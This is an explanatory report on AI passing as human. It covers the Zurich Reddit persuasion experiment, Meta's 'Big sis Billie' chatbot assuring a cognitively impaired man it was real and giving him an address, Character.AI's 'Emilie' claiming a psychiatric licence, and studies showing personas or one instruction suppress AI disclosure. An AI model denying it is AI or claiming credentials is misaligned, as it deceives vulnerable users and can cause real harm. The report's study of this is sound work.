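According to Jaidka and Ahmed, human comments in the forum differ from the AI comments. Most human counter-arguments make no claim to authority, and those that do rely more on experience than on outside sources. Humans also agree and disagree with the other person about equally often, whereas 93% of the AI comments contained disagreement and 73% contained some agreement.

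This contrast is suggestive, but the human figures come from earlier studies of other discussions. The kind of comment may also explain some of the difference, because the researchers' software wrote replies to posts, and the forum requires direct replies to disagree with something. Jaidka and Ahmed give no human figure for adopted identities, so it is unclear how far 42.9% exceeds the share of human comments that mention a job or a background. They also do not report whether comments with invented identities earned more deltas, which would help show whether the lies worked.

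### How members found out

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished collecting data, and described the message as a disclosure step in their study. The moderators questioned them, complained to the university and waited for its reply. On 26 April, almost six weeks after hearing from the researchers, the moderators told the forum's members.

In their draft, the researchers wrote that users "never raised concerns" that AI had produced the comments, and took this as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. But people can have suspicions without voicing them. Logan MacGregor, who became a moderator shortly before the researchers came forward, explained in Community Signal's *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment* that he had noticed one of the accounts while still an ordinary member. He was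 sure it was a bot and guessed that a foreign government was running it, but he did not report it.

The forum's rules may have kept others quiet. When the moderators announced the experiment, they reassured members that Rule 3 did not prevent them from discussing the fake accounts in the comments on the announcement. Members apparently understood the rule to restrict accusing accounts of being fake in normal discussions.

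Reddit's automated filters did much better than its users, catching 21 of the 34 accounts (62%) within two weeks. The other 13 kept posting for months. The researchers left the filters' results out of their draft, although these bear directly on how easily AI accounts can blend in. A Reddit spokesperson later said that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The team presumably used the same models for all 34 accounts, so the filters may have reacted to how the accounts behaved rather than to what they wrote.

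### The researchers' defence

The researchers argued that the experiment would not have worked without deception. People who know somebody is testing an AI's persuasiveness may resist it more than usual, so a study that asked for consent could not show how people would respond to a propagandist's hidden bots. The researchers also said that they had checked every comment, that their comments were a negligible share of the roughly 7,000 posted in the forum each day, and that the university's ethics committee had approved their approach.

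The need for realism is a reason to hide the AI from the people who might award the deltas, but it doesn't justify hiding the experiment from the moderators, who could have kept the secret. The moderators say they would have refused permission. One of them told Retraction Watch, for *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, that they help researchers who ask in advance but will not accept studies that manipulate members. Asking first would probably have ended the experiment, but that is hard to accept as a justification for not asking.

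Checking every comment was also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The researchers said none of their comments advocated harmful positions, yet The Decoder reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. A reviewer looking for harmful content can also easily approve a false life story, because the text can look harmless when the harm comes from readers believing it.

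The moderators argued that the experiment showed nothing new, noting that OpenAI had recently tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. According to Alpert and Adams, OpenAI recruited people to evaluate the replies, so it did not have to deceive anybody. But a recruited judge can find an argument persuasive without changing their own view, so this method does not fully replace a test in a live forum. The moderators' better argument was that the researchers had considered harm to individuals but ignored harm to the community.

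### The university's response

The chair of the ethics committee first told the moderators that the lead researcher had received a formal warning and that the committee would be stricter in future and consult communities before experiments. The committee had no legal power to prevent publication. The university also thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate, because the project had produced "important insights" and the risks were "minimal".

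After the moderators went public, a university spokeswoman said that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" in April 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). She said the committee had also advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim of approval, because they could not have used undisclosed AI accounts if they had followed those rules. However, the advice was not binding.

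The moderators add that the committee saw a plan to use arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. If so, the committee never assessed the profiling of users.

According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university also said that the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment. But the researchers had told the moderators that the university's review board had approved the study, and had given them an approval number. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling. She had not opened a formal investigation, partly because she did not yet know whether the university or individual researchers had run the study.

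### The apology and Reddit's legal demands

The researchers at first refused to apologise for the study or withhold their results, but changed their minds after the moderators' announcement brought worldwide press coverage. They then offered a "full and deeply felt apology", agreed not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data. They still maintained that they had acted in good faith, and said they regretted the discomfort the study may have caused. MacGregor thought the apology read as though a communications office had rewritten it, but he accepted it as a step towards resolving the matter.

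Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts, and Lee said it was contacting the university and the researchers with "formal legal demands". Reddit does not seem to have disclosed the demands or their outcome. The company also said it would do more to verify that its users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025), and in 2026 it introduced labels for bots.

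### What members lost

Members of the forum spent time and effort, though no money, on people who did not exist. Some changed their minds, and given how common the invented identities were, made-up experiences probably helped persuade some of them. A member who later learns this cannot easily undo the change, because they may no longer remember which part of the argument convinced them, and the rest of it may have been good.

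Members also lost some privacy. If the researchers divided the 1,061 posts evenly among the three conditions, they profiled the users behind about 350 of them. Reddit users post in public, but few would expect a stranger to collect their last 100 contributions and guess their ethnicity from them. After the apology, MacGregor still did not know whether the researchers would delete the data or whether anyone could notify every user who had talked to the accounts.

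### Effects on trust

The Atlantic reports that members called the experiment "violating", "shameful" and "infuriating". Much of their anger was at the researchers and the university, not at AI. MacGregor said the episode hurt more than the bots the moderators remove every day, because real people had chosen to do it. He believes the researchers meant well, which he admits is a minority view among the moderators, but he also thinks the experts best able to help communities deal with AI are "now distrusted because of this experiment". One of the researchers reported receiving dozens of death threats.

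The moderators seem to have gained some trust. Many members thanked them, although others criticized them for waiting so long to reveal the experiment and for keeping the researchers' names secret.

It is less clear whether members' trust in one another has fallen. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether people would still believe that they were talking to humans, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not. One reader of Retraction Watch commented that such trust had been misplaced to begin with. On that view the experiment only corrected a mistake, but the forum's ban on undisclosed AI had given members who relied on it some reason for their trust. Another reader replied that if AI comments became common, "I at least would become unpersuadable", which would be a serious loss for a forum whose members come to have their minds changed.

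All of this is testimony, much of it from people who were angry enough to comment or whom journalists chose to interview. No published study seems to have measured whether members posted less, awarded fewer deltas or more often accused one another of using AI after April 2025. Researchers could count posts and deltas in the forum's public record without deceiving anybody. They would have to allow for the US presidential election of November 2024, which made the forum unusually busy around the time the experiment began.

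## Chatbots that said they were a real woman and a licensed psychiatrist

The researchers who posted on r/changemyview hid their use of AI from readers, but Meta and Character.AI put notices in their chats that users were talking to AI or fictional characters. In two well-documented cases, a chatbot contradicted the notice. Meta's "Big sis Billie" told a 76-year-old man that it was real and gave him an address in New York, and he died after a fall on his way there. "Emilie", on Character.AI, told a state investigator that it was a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania.

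### A retired chef and "Big sis Billie"

Thongbue Wongbandue, known as Bue, was a retired chef in Piscataway, New Jersey. He had a stroke in 2017, and his family says he never regained the concentration he needed to cook. Facebook was his main social outlet apart from his wife and children. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost while walking in his neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

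His family later gave his chat transcripts to Reuters. Its reporter Jeff Horwitz used them to reconstruct what happened (*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, 2025).

Users create most of the chatbots on Meta's platforms, but Meta created Big sis Billie itself. In autumn 2023 it launched 28 AI personas, including "Billie", an older-sister character with the likeness of the television star Kendall Jenner. Meta deleted these personas within a year but kept Big sis Billie, a version of the character, on Facebook Messenger. This version had a picture of a different woman but the same opening message, in which it introduced itself as "your older sister and confidante".

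Bue's first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typing error. His whole conversation with the chatbot comes to about a thousand words. At first he treated it as a sister and said it should visit him. It asked whether he meant a "sisterly sleepover" or something more. In garbled messages, Bue said that he had had a stroke and was confused, but that he liked Billie. When he wrote that he would not die before they met, the chatbot said its feelings went beyond sisterly love. He suggested waiting until they had met.

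The chatbot then offered to come to New Jersey that weekend. Bue said he could travel instead, and it told him it lived a 20-minute drive away and could leave its door unlocked. He asked repeatedly whether it was real. It replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where it lived, it gave him a street address, an apartment number and a door code.

On 25 March 2025 Bue packed a suitcase. Linda knew he had no friends left in the city and suspected that somebody was luring him there to rob him. She and their daughter, Julie, tried to talk him out of going, and Linda hid his phone. Their son called the police, who said they could not stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. That evening, while hurrying to catch a train, he fell near a university car park and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March, after three days on life support.

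The day after Bue fell, his family looked through his phone and learned that he had been messaging a chatbot. They found nothing useful in his calls and texts, so they opened Messenger, where Big sis Billie was at the top of his inbox. "Mom, it's an AI," Julie said. Bue had set off believing that a woman was waiting for him, and he never found out otherwise because he was on life support before anyone could correct him.

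The chatbot gave him a reason to rush for a train in the dark, although it did not directly cause his fall, and a man who had got lost near his home might have had an accident on some other walk. Julie thinks he would probably have been deterred if the chatbot had not told him it was real. That is plausible, because he asked for this assurance before he asked for the address. His family's warnings had failed, but they had warned him about a robber because they did not know that the woman didn't exist.

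### What Meta's rules allowed

Horwitz also saw a Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which staff and contractors used to decide what the company's chatbots could say. It did not restrict chatbots from telling users they were talking to a real person or from suggesting meetings in person.

Meta had therefore allowed the claim by leaving it out of the rules, but had not instructed chatbots to make it. Elsewhere, the company explicitly permitted false statements. In one example, a chatbot could tell someone that advanced colon cancer is typically treated with healing crystals, because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". Another passage allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

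A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, confirmed that the document was genuine. He said that the examples involving children were erroneous and that Meta had removed them and was revising the standards. When Horwitz published his report in August 2025, Meta had not changed the provisions that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults. Meta declined to discuss Bue's death or explain why its chatbots could tell users that they were real. It said that the chatbot was not Jenner and did not claim to be her, but Bue had mistaken it for a real woman, not for Jenner.

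Four months after Bue's death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Big sis Billie and other Meta personas and found the same behavior. The personas often suggested meeting in person without prompting and assured the reporter that they were real. Big sis Billie proposed a date at a real rooftop bar near New York's Penn Station.

Current and former employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on keeping people engaged with its chatbots. Two of them said that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had scolded managers in 2024 because safety restrictions were making the chatbots boring. These accounts support the view that Meta wanted flirtatious and lively characters. They are weaker evidence that anyone at Meta wanted users to think the characters were human, although a company that encourages romance with its chatbots should expect some users to ask whether they are talking to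 a real person.

Bue's family does not seem to have sued Meta.

### "Emilie" and the Pennsylvania lawsuit

Character.AI lets users create characters, give them personalities and publish them for other people to talk to. Users have made more than 18 million. In spring 2026 William King, who investigates professional misconduct for the state of Pennsylvania, opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. He chose Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

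The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) gives King's account of his conversation with the chatbot Emilie. He told it that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. It mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess if medication would help, it answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

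Emilie claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered as a psychiatrist in the United Kingdom. When King asked about Pennsylvania, it replied, "I actually am licensed in PA," said it had once worked in Philadelphia, and gave a licence number that was not valid for a doctor in the state.

Pennsylvania announced that its investigation had found several characters, including Emilie, that claimed to be licensed medical professionals, but it described only one as claiming a Pennsylvania licence.

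Character.AI's users had had about 45,500 interactions with Emilie by 17 April 2026. This figure counts interactions rather than people, and the state does not define an interaction in its complaint. If every message counts as one, 455 conversations of 100 messages would reach the total. The state quotes only King's conversation, so it is unclear how often Emilie claimed a licence or whether anybody believed it. King knew he was testing a chatbot. His evidence shows what Emilie would tell a user who asked, but not what other users thought.

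Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, on 1 May 2026, arguing that it broke the state's Medical Practice Act through Emilie. The Act forbids people who are not medical doctors from practising medicine or holding themselves out as authorised to practise it, for instance by using the title "physician". The state does not need to prove that anyone was fooled or hurt for a court to order the practice to stop. It asked for such an order, but not for money.

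The FTC's deception test for advertisements would depend on how a reasonable user would have understood Emilie's words. The Medical Practice Act may let a court skip that question, because falsely claiming a licence is itself the offence. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, the lawyer Roee Amir, the bioethicist Vardit Ravitsky and the law professor Glenn Cohen write that this appears to be the first time a state medical board has gone to court over a chatbot under such a law. They note that the board does not allege that Emilie's answers were medically inaccurate.

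In its defence, the company says that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries disclaimers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026). A spokesperson called the disclaimers "robust" and said they made clear that nobody should rely on a character for professional advice. The state does not mention the disclaimers in its complaint.

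To rule on this defence, the court would have to decide whether a fictional character can hold itself out as a doctor. An actor who plays a doctor on television does not break the law, but the actor does not ask viewers about their symptoms or give a licence number to a viewer who asks for one.

### Where the case stands

The court does not seem to have ruled yet. Lehigh Daily reported that the state also wanted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would apply while the case continued, but there is no sign that it has obtained one.

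Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the service if it could not find a suitable buyer.

Bankruptcy automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company, with an exception for states acting as regulators rather than as creditors collecting a debt. Mayer Brown's *Regulator or Creditor* (2020) warns that the distinction is not always clear. Pennsylvania has a good claim to the exception because it wants the conduct to stop and has not asked for payment.

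The sale of the service could matter more than the pause, because the new owner would control the characters and it is unclear whether an order against the old company would bind it. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month. Pennsylvania and other states told the court in October that any sale must deal with unresolved safety problems. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that these problems include chatbots posing as doctors.

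Even if Pennsylvania wins, the ruling might have limited effect. Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen expect explicit claims to a licence to become rare, because companies can remove them fairly easily and now have a strong reason to. The harder cases will involve chatbots that claim no title but still discuss symptoms and suggest treatment. Psychiatrists and therapists treat people largely by talking to them, so it is hard to say when a conversation becomes medical practice. In one lawsuit that already raises this problem, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

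### Whether a notice cancels a direct assurance

Both companies can point to accurate notices. The text at the top of Bue's chat read, "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." The letters "AI" also stayed on screen beneath Billie's name. If Bue had read and understood either notice, he would have had good reason to doubt that a woman was writing to him.

But the first few messages pushed the longer notice off the screen. The letters that remained were in small type, and Billie's picture had a blue tick next to it, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic. A user who wondered whether Billie was genuine could easily have taken the tick as confirmation.

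The notice also helped only people who knew what "AI" meant. When Julie told her mother that Billie was an AI, Linda answered, "It's a what?" Linda was a retired hospital nurse, and nothing in Horwitz's account suggests that she was confused. This was only one person's reaction at a terrible moment, but it shows that a short label can fail with users who have no impairment.

Emilie's case raises a different problem with wording, because many people see no contradiction between "AI" and "licensed". They might suppose that the state had approved an AI psychiatrist. A notice that the character is fictional contradicts the claim to be licensed more directly, but users still have to work out which parts are invented, since a fictional doctor can give accurate information about depression.

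Timing probably matters most. A notice at the top of a chat appears before the user has any doubts. The assurance comes later, in answer to the user's own question, and from the chatbot, which seems best placed to know. Bue asked several times whether Billie was real, so he had doubts, which the letters "AI" may have helped to raise. The chatbot's assurance then removed them, and so seems to have cancelled the notice's effect. More frequent notices would reduce this problem but not end it. New York, for example, requires a reminder at least every three hours, and a conversation as short as Bue's could easily fit between two reminders.

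Neither Horwitz nor the Pennsylvania investigators measured how many users see or believe these notices. The nearest evidence is from the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which a general warning did not stop students from relying on an AI adviser's wrong answers. That warning was about accuracy, not identity, and the students were not looking for company or medical help. The result still suggests that a general warning at the start protects users only weakly against a confident answer later.

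Courts have come close to this question without answering it. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character Technologies after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to one of its characters. One of her claims was under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. The company said it prominently tells users that its characters are not real people. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including the one about deception. The parties then settled, and the case ended in October 2026. As of that month, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026).

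### The argument that users are playing along

Most people who talk to these characters probably know that they are software. Emilie's profile reads like instructions for a role-playing game, since it gives the user a part too. In such a game, a psychiatrist who is asked about her licence should say that she has one, and a character that kept breaking character would be tiresome. On this view, Character.AI deceives its users no more than a novelist deceives readers. King had also created his own character to talk to the others, which the company could cite as evidence that the whole conversation was role-play.

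This defence is reasonable for many conversations, but it depends on the user knowing which statements are part of the game. In what Natale calls banal deception, users likewise take part in an illusion they could drop at any time.

Bue could not easily set the fiction aside. Playing along requires remembering that the story is made up, which is hard for someone whose memory and judgement are failing. He had told the chatbot about his stroke and his confusion. Horwitz writes that he never expressed a wish for romantic role-play. Unlike someone playing a game, he needed to know whether Billie was real so that he could decide whether to make a journey.

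A character could be designed to stay in its role for nearly all of a conversation and step out only when a user seems to be asking sincerely whether it is human. A company might object that it can't design every character for its most vulnerable users without spoiling things for everybody else, but this change would rarely affect other users. The software would sometimes misjudge and interrupt a game, which would briefly irritate the player. Staying in character when the question is sincere is a worse mistake, because it can send a confused man to an address where nobody is waiting for him.

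The defence is also weaker when a chatbot claims a professional licence, even if the user is of sound mind. Patients usually can't judge a doctor's skill, so they rely on the licence as a sign that someone else has checked it. A user can therefore enjoy Emilie as a character and still take its remarks about medication more seriously because it claims to have a licence. The licence number makes this worse because it looks verifiable, which would lead many users not to check it.

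Some people bring real symptoms to chatbots. In a 2026 American Psychological Association survey, which Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen cite, 39% of psychologists reported having patients who used AI to diagnose themselves. About a third had patients who used it to help with treatment or as an additional mental health professional. These are percentages of psychologists, not patients, and they don't show that anyone mistook a chatbot for a human or a licensed doctor. But they make it unlikely that everyone who searches Character.AI for "psychiatry" is looking for fiction.

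Such users may also get bad help. Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen describe a study of language models and therapy chatbots, including a "Licensed CBT Therapist" on Character.AI. (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment.) The researchers reported that chatbots stigmatised mental illness, mishandled emergencies and encouraged delusions.

### Blame, and what users confided

Bue's trust in Billie never fell, because nobody could tell him the truth in time. His wife and daughter did lose trust, and they were angry at Meta. Both told Horwitz that they were not against AI, only against how Meta was using it. Linda could see some good in digital companions for people her age with depression. Julie did not mind that the chatbot told her father what he wanted to hear, but she asked, "why did it have to lie?"

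No similar testimony has come from Emilie's users, so nobody knows whether any of them felt deceived, but they may have lost some privacy. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) reports that in November 2026 the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the company's plan to sell users' data. *Character.AI Chat Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that California's attorney general said users, including children, had shared personal thoughts with chatbots posing as "therapist" and "physician" characters.

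A person who describes symptoms to a psychiatrist normally expects confidentiality. Emilie's title could suggest the same protection even if the chatbot never promised it. The company denies selling data to a data buyer. It says that chat histories will pass to the new owner so that adult users can keep their accounts, and that the transfer will exclude accounts belonging to under-18s. An adult who confided in Emilie as a doctor would still have that conversation passed to a company they had never heard of.

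## Whether people can tell, and whether a chatbot will say

Thongbue Wongbandue asked the chatbot "Big sis Billie" several times whether it was real, and it assured him that it was. People who doubt whether a stranger online is human can judge from the conversation or ask outright. Researchers have tested both methods, and neither works well against a chatbot set up to pass as human.

### A week on WhatsApp with a hidden AI

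In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend someone by text message for weeks and then talk them into a fake investment. To see whether AI could do the befriending, they recruited volunteers, mostly through a university, telling them the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer spent at least 15 minutes a day chatting on WhatsApp with each of two partners. The volunteers thought both were people, but one was an AI system.

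The human partners were recruits from the same university who had six hours of training. They and the AI followed similar plans based on scammers' playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic. An ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers told participants the truth at the end.

Before learning the truth, the 22 people who finished the week rated how much they trusted each partner. The AI scored higher overall, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Its lead was clearest on emotional trust, such as whether participants felt they could confide in their partner. On reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise, the difference could have been due to chance.

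On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about 10 people), while the human partners persuaded 18% (about 4).

With so few people, a gap of six could be due to chance. Everyone received both requests, so the comparison depends on how many people agreed to only one. The gap is statistically significant by the usual standard only if everyone who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's.

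The two requests also came with different pretexts. The human partners recommended a puzzle app. The AI recommended a productivity app, which it had introduced two days earlier as a friend's project that it was helping to improve. Some participants may have wanted to do their partner a favour or had more use for a productivity app. The researchers could have ruled this out by swapping the apps for half of the participants.

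Another 10 people withdrew from the study because of the time it took or a lack of interest. People who found the AI dull or odd were probably more likely to lose interest, so those who stayed may have liked it more than most people would.

The AI may also have won trust by being more attentive than the human partners. Participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". The human partners were doing a work task, whereas real scammers have months of practice. The experiment is good evidence that a hidden AI can win people's trust over a week, but much weaker evidence that it does so better than a professional fraudster.

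Some participants had briefly suspected their AI partner. One asked the partner whether he was using AI to write his replies, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. After learning that the partner was an AI, this participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, but not which, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more obvious than they were. Hindsight bias can explain why participants now saw many warning signs, but not why they chose correctly so often. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. The conversations probably contained clues that participants had no reason to look for while they thought both partners were human.

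### Turing tests

People who know they are chatting with one human and one machine can still fail to tell which is which after a short conversation. In the three-party version of Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges text messages with both at the same time, then says which is the human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first released in 2025) reports experiments with 126 students and 158 paid online workers, who took turns as judges and as the humans being judged. Each round lasted up to five minutes.

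All the language models had instructions to convince the judge that they were human. Some also had the persona of a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human.

| System | Student judges | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
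| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA, the 1960s program | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Judges who were guessing would pick the machine as the human half of the time, so a system passes if it is picked at a rate not reliably below 50%. Both models passed when given a persona, but without one they failed when the judges were students.

Overall, judges chose GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human 73% of the time, almost three times as often as they chose the real person. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, the rate would have been close to 50%. Judges evidently noticed some difference but misjudged which one was human. Jones and Bergen explain that the test measures how well someone's messages match a judge's idea of a human, and real people do not always match it. The human participants were not told to play a likeable character, and such instructions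 might have raised their scores too.

A rate above 50% means less when the judge talks to only one partner, because a judge who calls everyone human would give a machine a rate of 100%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports an earlier test of this kind, in which judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real people for humans only 67% of the time.

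A few more minutes do not seem to help people much. In a 15-minute version with 205 new participants, judges chose GPT-5 with a persona 59% of the time and Llama 56%. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which people tried to tell real social media discussions from simulated ones, also found no significant effect of length. The WhatsApp participants did far better when they finally had to choose, possibly because they had a week of messages to think back on.

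Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because language models are trained on much less Finnish text than English. They let the model, ChatGPT 5.2, write its own instructions from a description of the game, so its results can't be attributed to a persona carefully written by researchers. Of 36 Finnish judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the AI and 3 were undecided. This counts as a pass, but with so few judges the true accuracy could plausibly be as high as two thirds.

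The results with a persona are more relevant to fraud, since anyone who wants a chatbot to pass as human can give it one. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Cameron Jones concludes that people should be "much less confident" that strangers online are human. How much less depends on how common bots are in a particular place, which a Turing test cannot measure. If a short chat gives no evidence either way, it doesn't change the chance that the stranger is a bot.

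### Posts that a person wrote and AI rewrote

Much of the AI-written text people read online began as somebody's own draft. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two AI models rewrite six real posts from before 2020. Each of 214 people read one original post and three rewritten posts. They first rated how trustworthy the posts were, without knowing AI was involved, and then judged whether a human had written each post without AI.

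Their judgments were right 49.1% of the time. They recognised 67.3% of the human posts but only 43.0% of the rewritten ones.

Joos and colleagues describe this as close to chance, but the overall figure is a poor measure of ability. Three quarters of the posts were rewritten, so somebody who answered "AI" every time would have scored 75%. Readers suspected AI 43% of the time for rewritten posts and 22% of the time for originals, so they could tell the difference to some extent, but they usually assumed a human author when they were unsure. That assumption may be one reason no member of r/changemyview is known to have reported the Zurich researchers' accounts as AI.

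Having a model rewrite a post made almost no difference to trust on average (0.016 points on a five-point scale), but readers rated trust higher when the model had been allowed to add a new idea than when it had only refined the post. They had no way of knowing that the added idea did not come from the author. This is a milder problem than a bot posing as a person, because a real author still chose to publish the post and can answer for it.

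### Why familiar cues mislead

People often look for typos, slang and a casual tone as signs of a human writer. Judges in Jones and Bergen's tests gave this kind of reason most often. In the Finnish test, one judge pointed to a missing comma and a colloquial word similar to "gonna". When Finnish judges relied on language, they were wrong more often than right, by 35 percentage points.

People probably learned this cue from ordinary chatbots, which write neat, formal prose by default. But a language model can use slang on request. If the real person writes formally, which is more likely in a study, a judge who relies on slang will then mistake the machine for the human. In the LinkedIn study, though, asking a model not to sound like AI did not make its posts harder to detect. Readers detected 44.6% of those posts, compared with 38.7% of posts that the model had only been asked to refine.

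Questions about human life are also less useful than they seem. Judges in Jones and Bergen's tests did poorly when they asked about the weather or human experiences. People have written a lot about being in love or feeling the wind on their face, so models have plenty of text to imitate. Finnish judges did slightly better than chance when they looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes.

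Jones and Bergen's judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges did this, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway. Talking this way to a stranger who might be human would also be awkward. If a partner didn't know something that an AI would be expected to know, that was a good sign that the partner was human. Judges who knew about language models or often used chatbots were no more accurate than the others.

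Speech may give more away than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judging spoken dialogues were right about 73% of the time.

### Asking outright

The simplest test is to ask, "Are you a robot?" For *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, Gros, Li and Yu (2021) put 100 versions of this question to several systems in January 2021. Amazon's Alexa confirmed that it was not human 15 times, and Google Assistant did so 35 times. Blender, a research chatbot trained on human conversations, did so only 8 times, or 43 times when its persona stressed that it was a chatbot. People talking to each other rarely say that they are machines, so a system that imitates them has few examples of the right answer to learn from. Gros and colleagues worked mainly on helping software recognise the question however it is phrased.

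Today's models usually recognise when someone is asking whether they are an AI, and their answers depend heavily on the role they have been given. *RealityTest* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested 17 text models in roles such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion. The models' instructions did not mention whether to admit to being AI. The questions came from real people, and the table shows how often some of the models admitted to being AI when asked directly.

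| Model | Share of answers admitting to being AI |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 13% |
| Lowest of the 17 models | 8% |

Google's models were among the least likely to admit to being AI. Evasive replies also counted as failures to admit it, so a low rate does not mean that a model claimed to be human in all its other answers. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the model did, so a user might get a different answer by rephrasing the question.

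A company or fraudster can easily suppress these admissions. When the researchers added a single sentence telling the best models never to say they were AI, admissions fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from almost 90% with no role to below 5%. Gressel and colleagues found the same weakness when they gave the WhatsApp persona to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. They asked each model five direct questions, 20 times each, and the models did not admit to being AI in any of the 300 answers.

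A professional role can have a similar effect without any instruction to hide. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 openly available models about their expertise, beginning with how they had acquired their knowledge. With no persona, or as an "AI assistant", they revealed that they were AI in at least 99.8% of answers. With a professional persona, the average fell to 36.2%:

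| Persona | Share of answers revealing AI |
|---|---|
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

The average rate at which individual models disclosed being an AI ranged from 2.8% to 74.2%, and larger models did not reliably disclose it more often. The rate was only 3.8% in the neurosurgeon persona's first answer. One model described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations, much as "Emilie" claimed to have trained at Imperial College London.

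Diep did not ask the models directly whether they were AI, so these rates are not comparable with those in *RealityTest*. Diep's rates may be closer to what happens in practice, because many people never ask. *RealityTest* asked 784 people what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions, 18% were questions about the other party's life or background, and 37% did not probe at all. People were less direct in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match.

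If a stranger admits to being an AI, that is useful evidence, since humans rarely claim to be one. If a stranger doesn't admit it, that may mean very little. Suppose half of the strangers someone suspects of being bots really are bots, and no human claims to be one. If the bots admit it 92% of the time, a stranger who doesn't admit it has about a 7% chance of being a bot. If they admit it 13% of the time, the chance is about 47%. Asking can also leave someone more deceived, as it did the WhatsApp participant who stopped doubting when the AI denied being one.

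### Why role-play makes the right answer disputed

As with "Emilie", users who have knowingly chosen a role-play may want the character to stay in its part, even when they ask whether it is human. The case is different when a company or fraudster has written the role without the user's knowledge. The WhatsApp participants had not agreed to have their partner pretend to be human. But the model may receive much the same instructions in both cases, and it has no direct way to check what the user knows. Even users who began by playing along may become less aware that they are talking to AI, which is partly why *RealityTest* treats AI companions as a separate kind of case.

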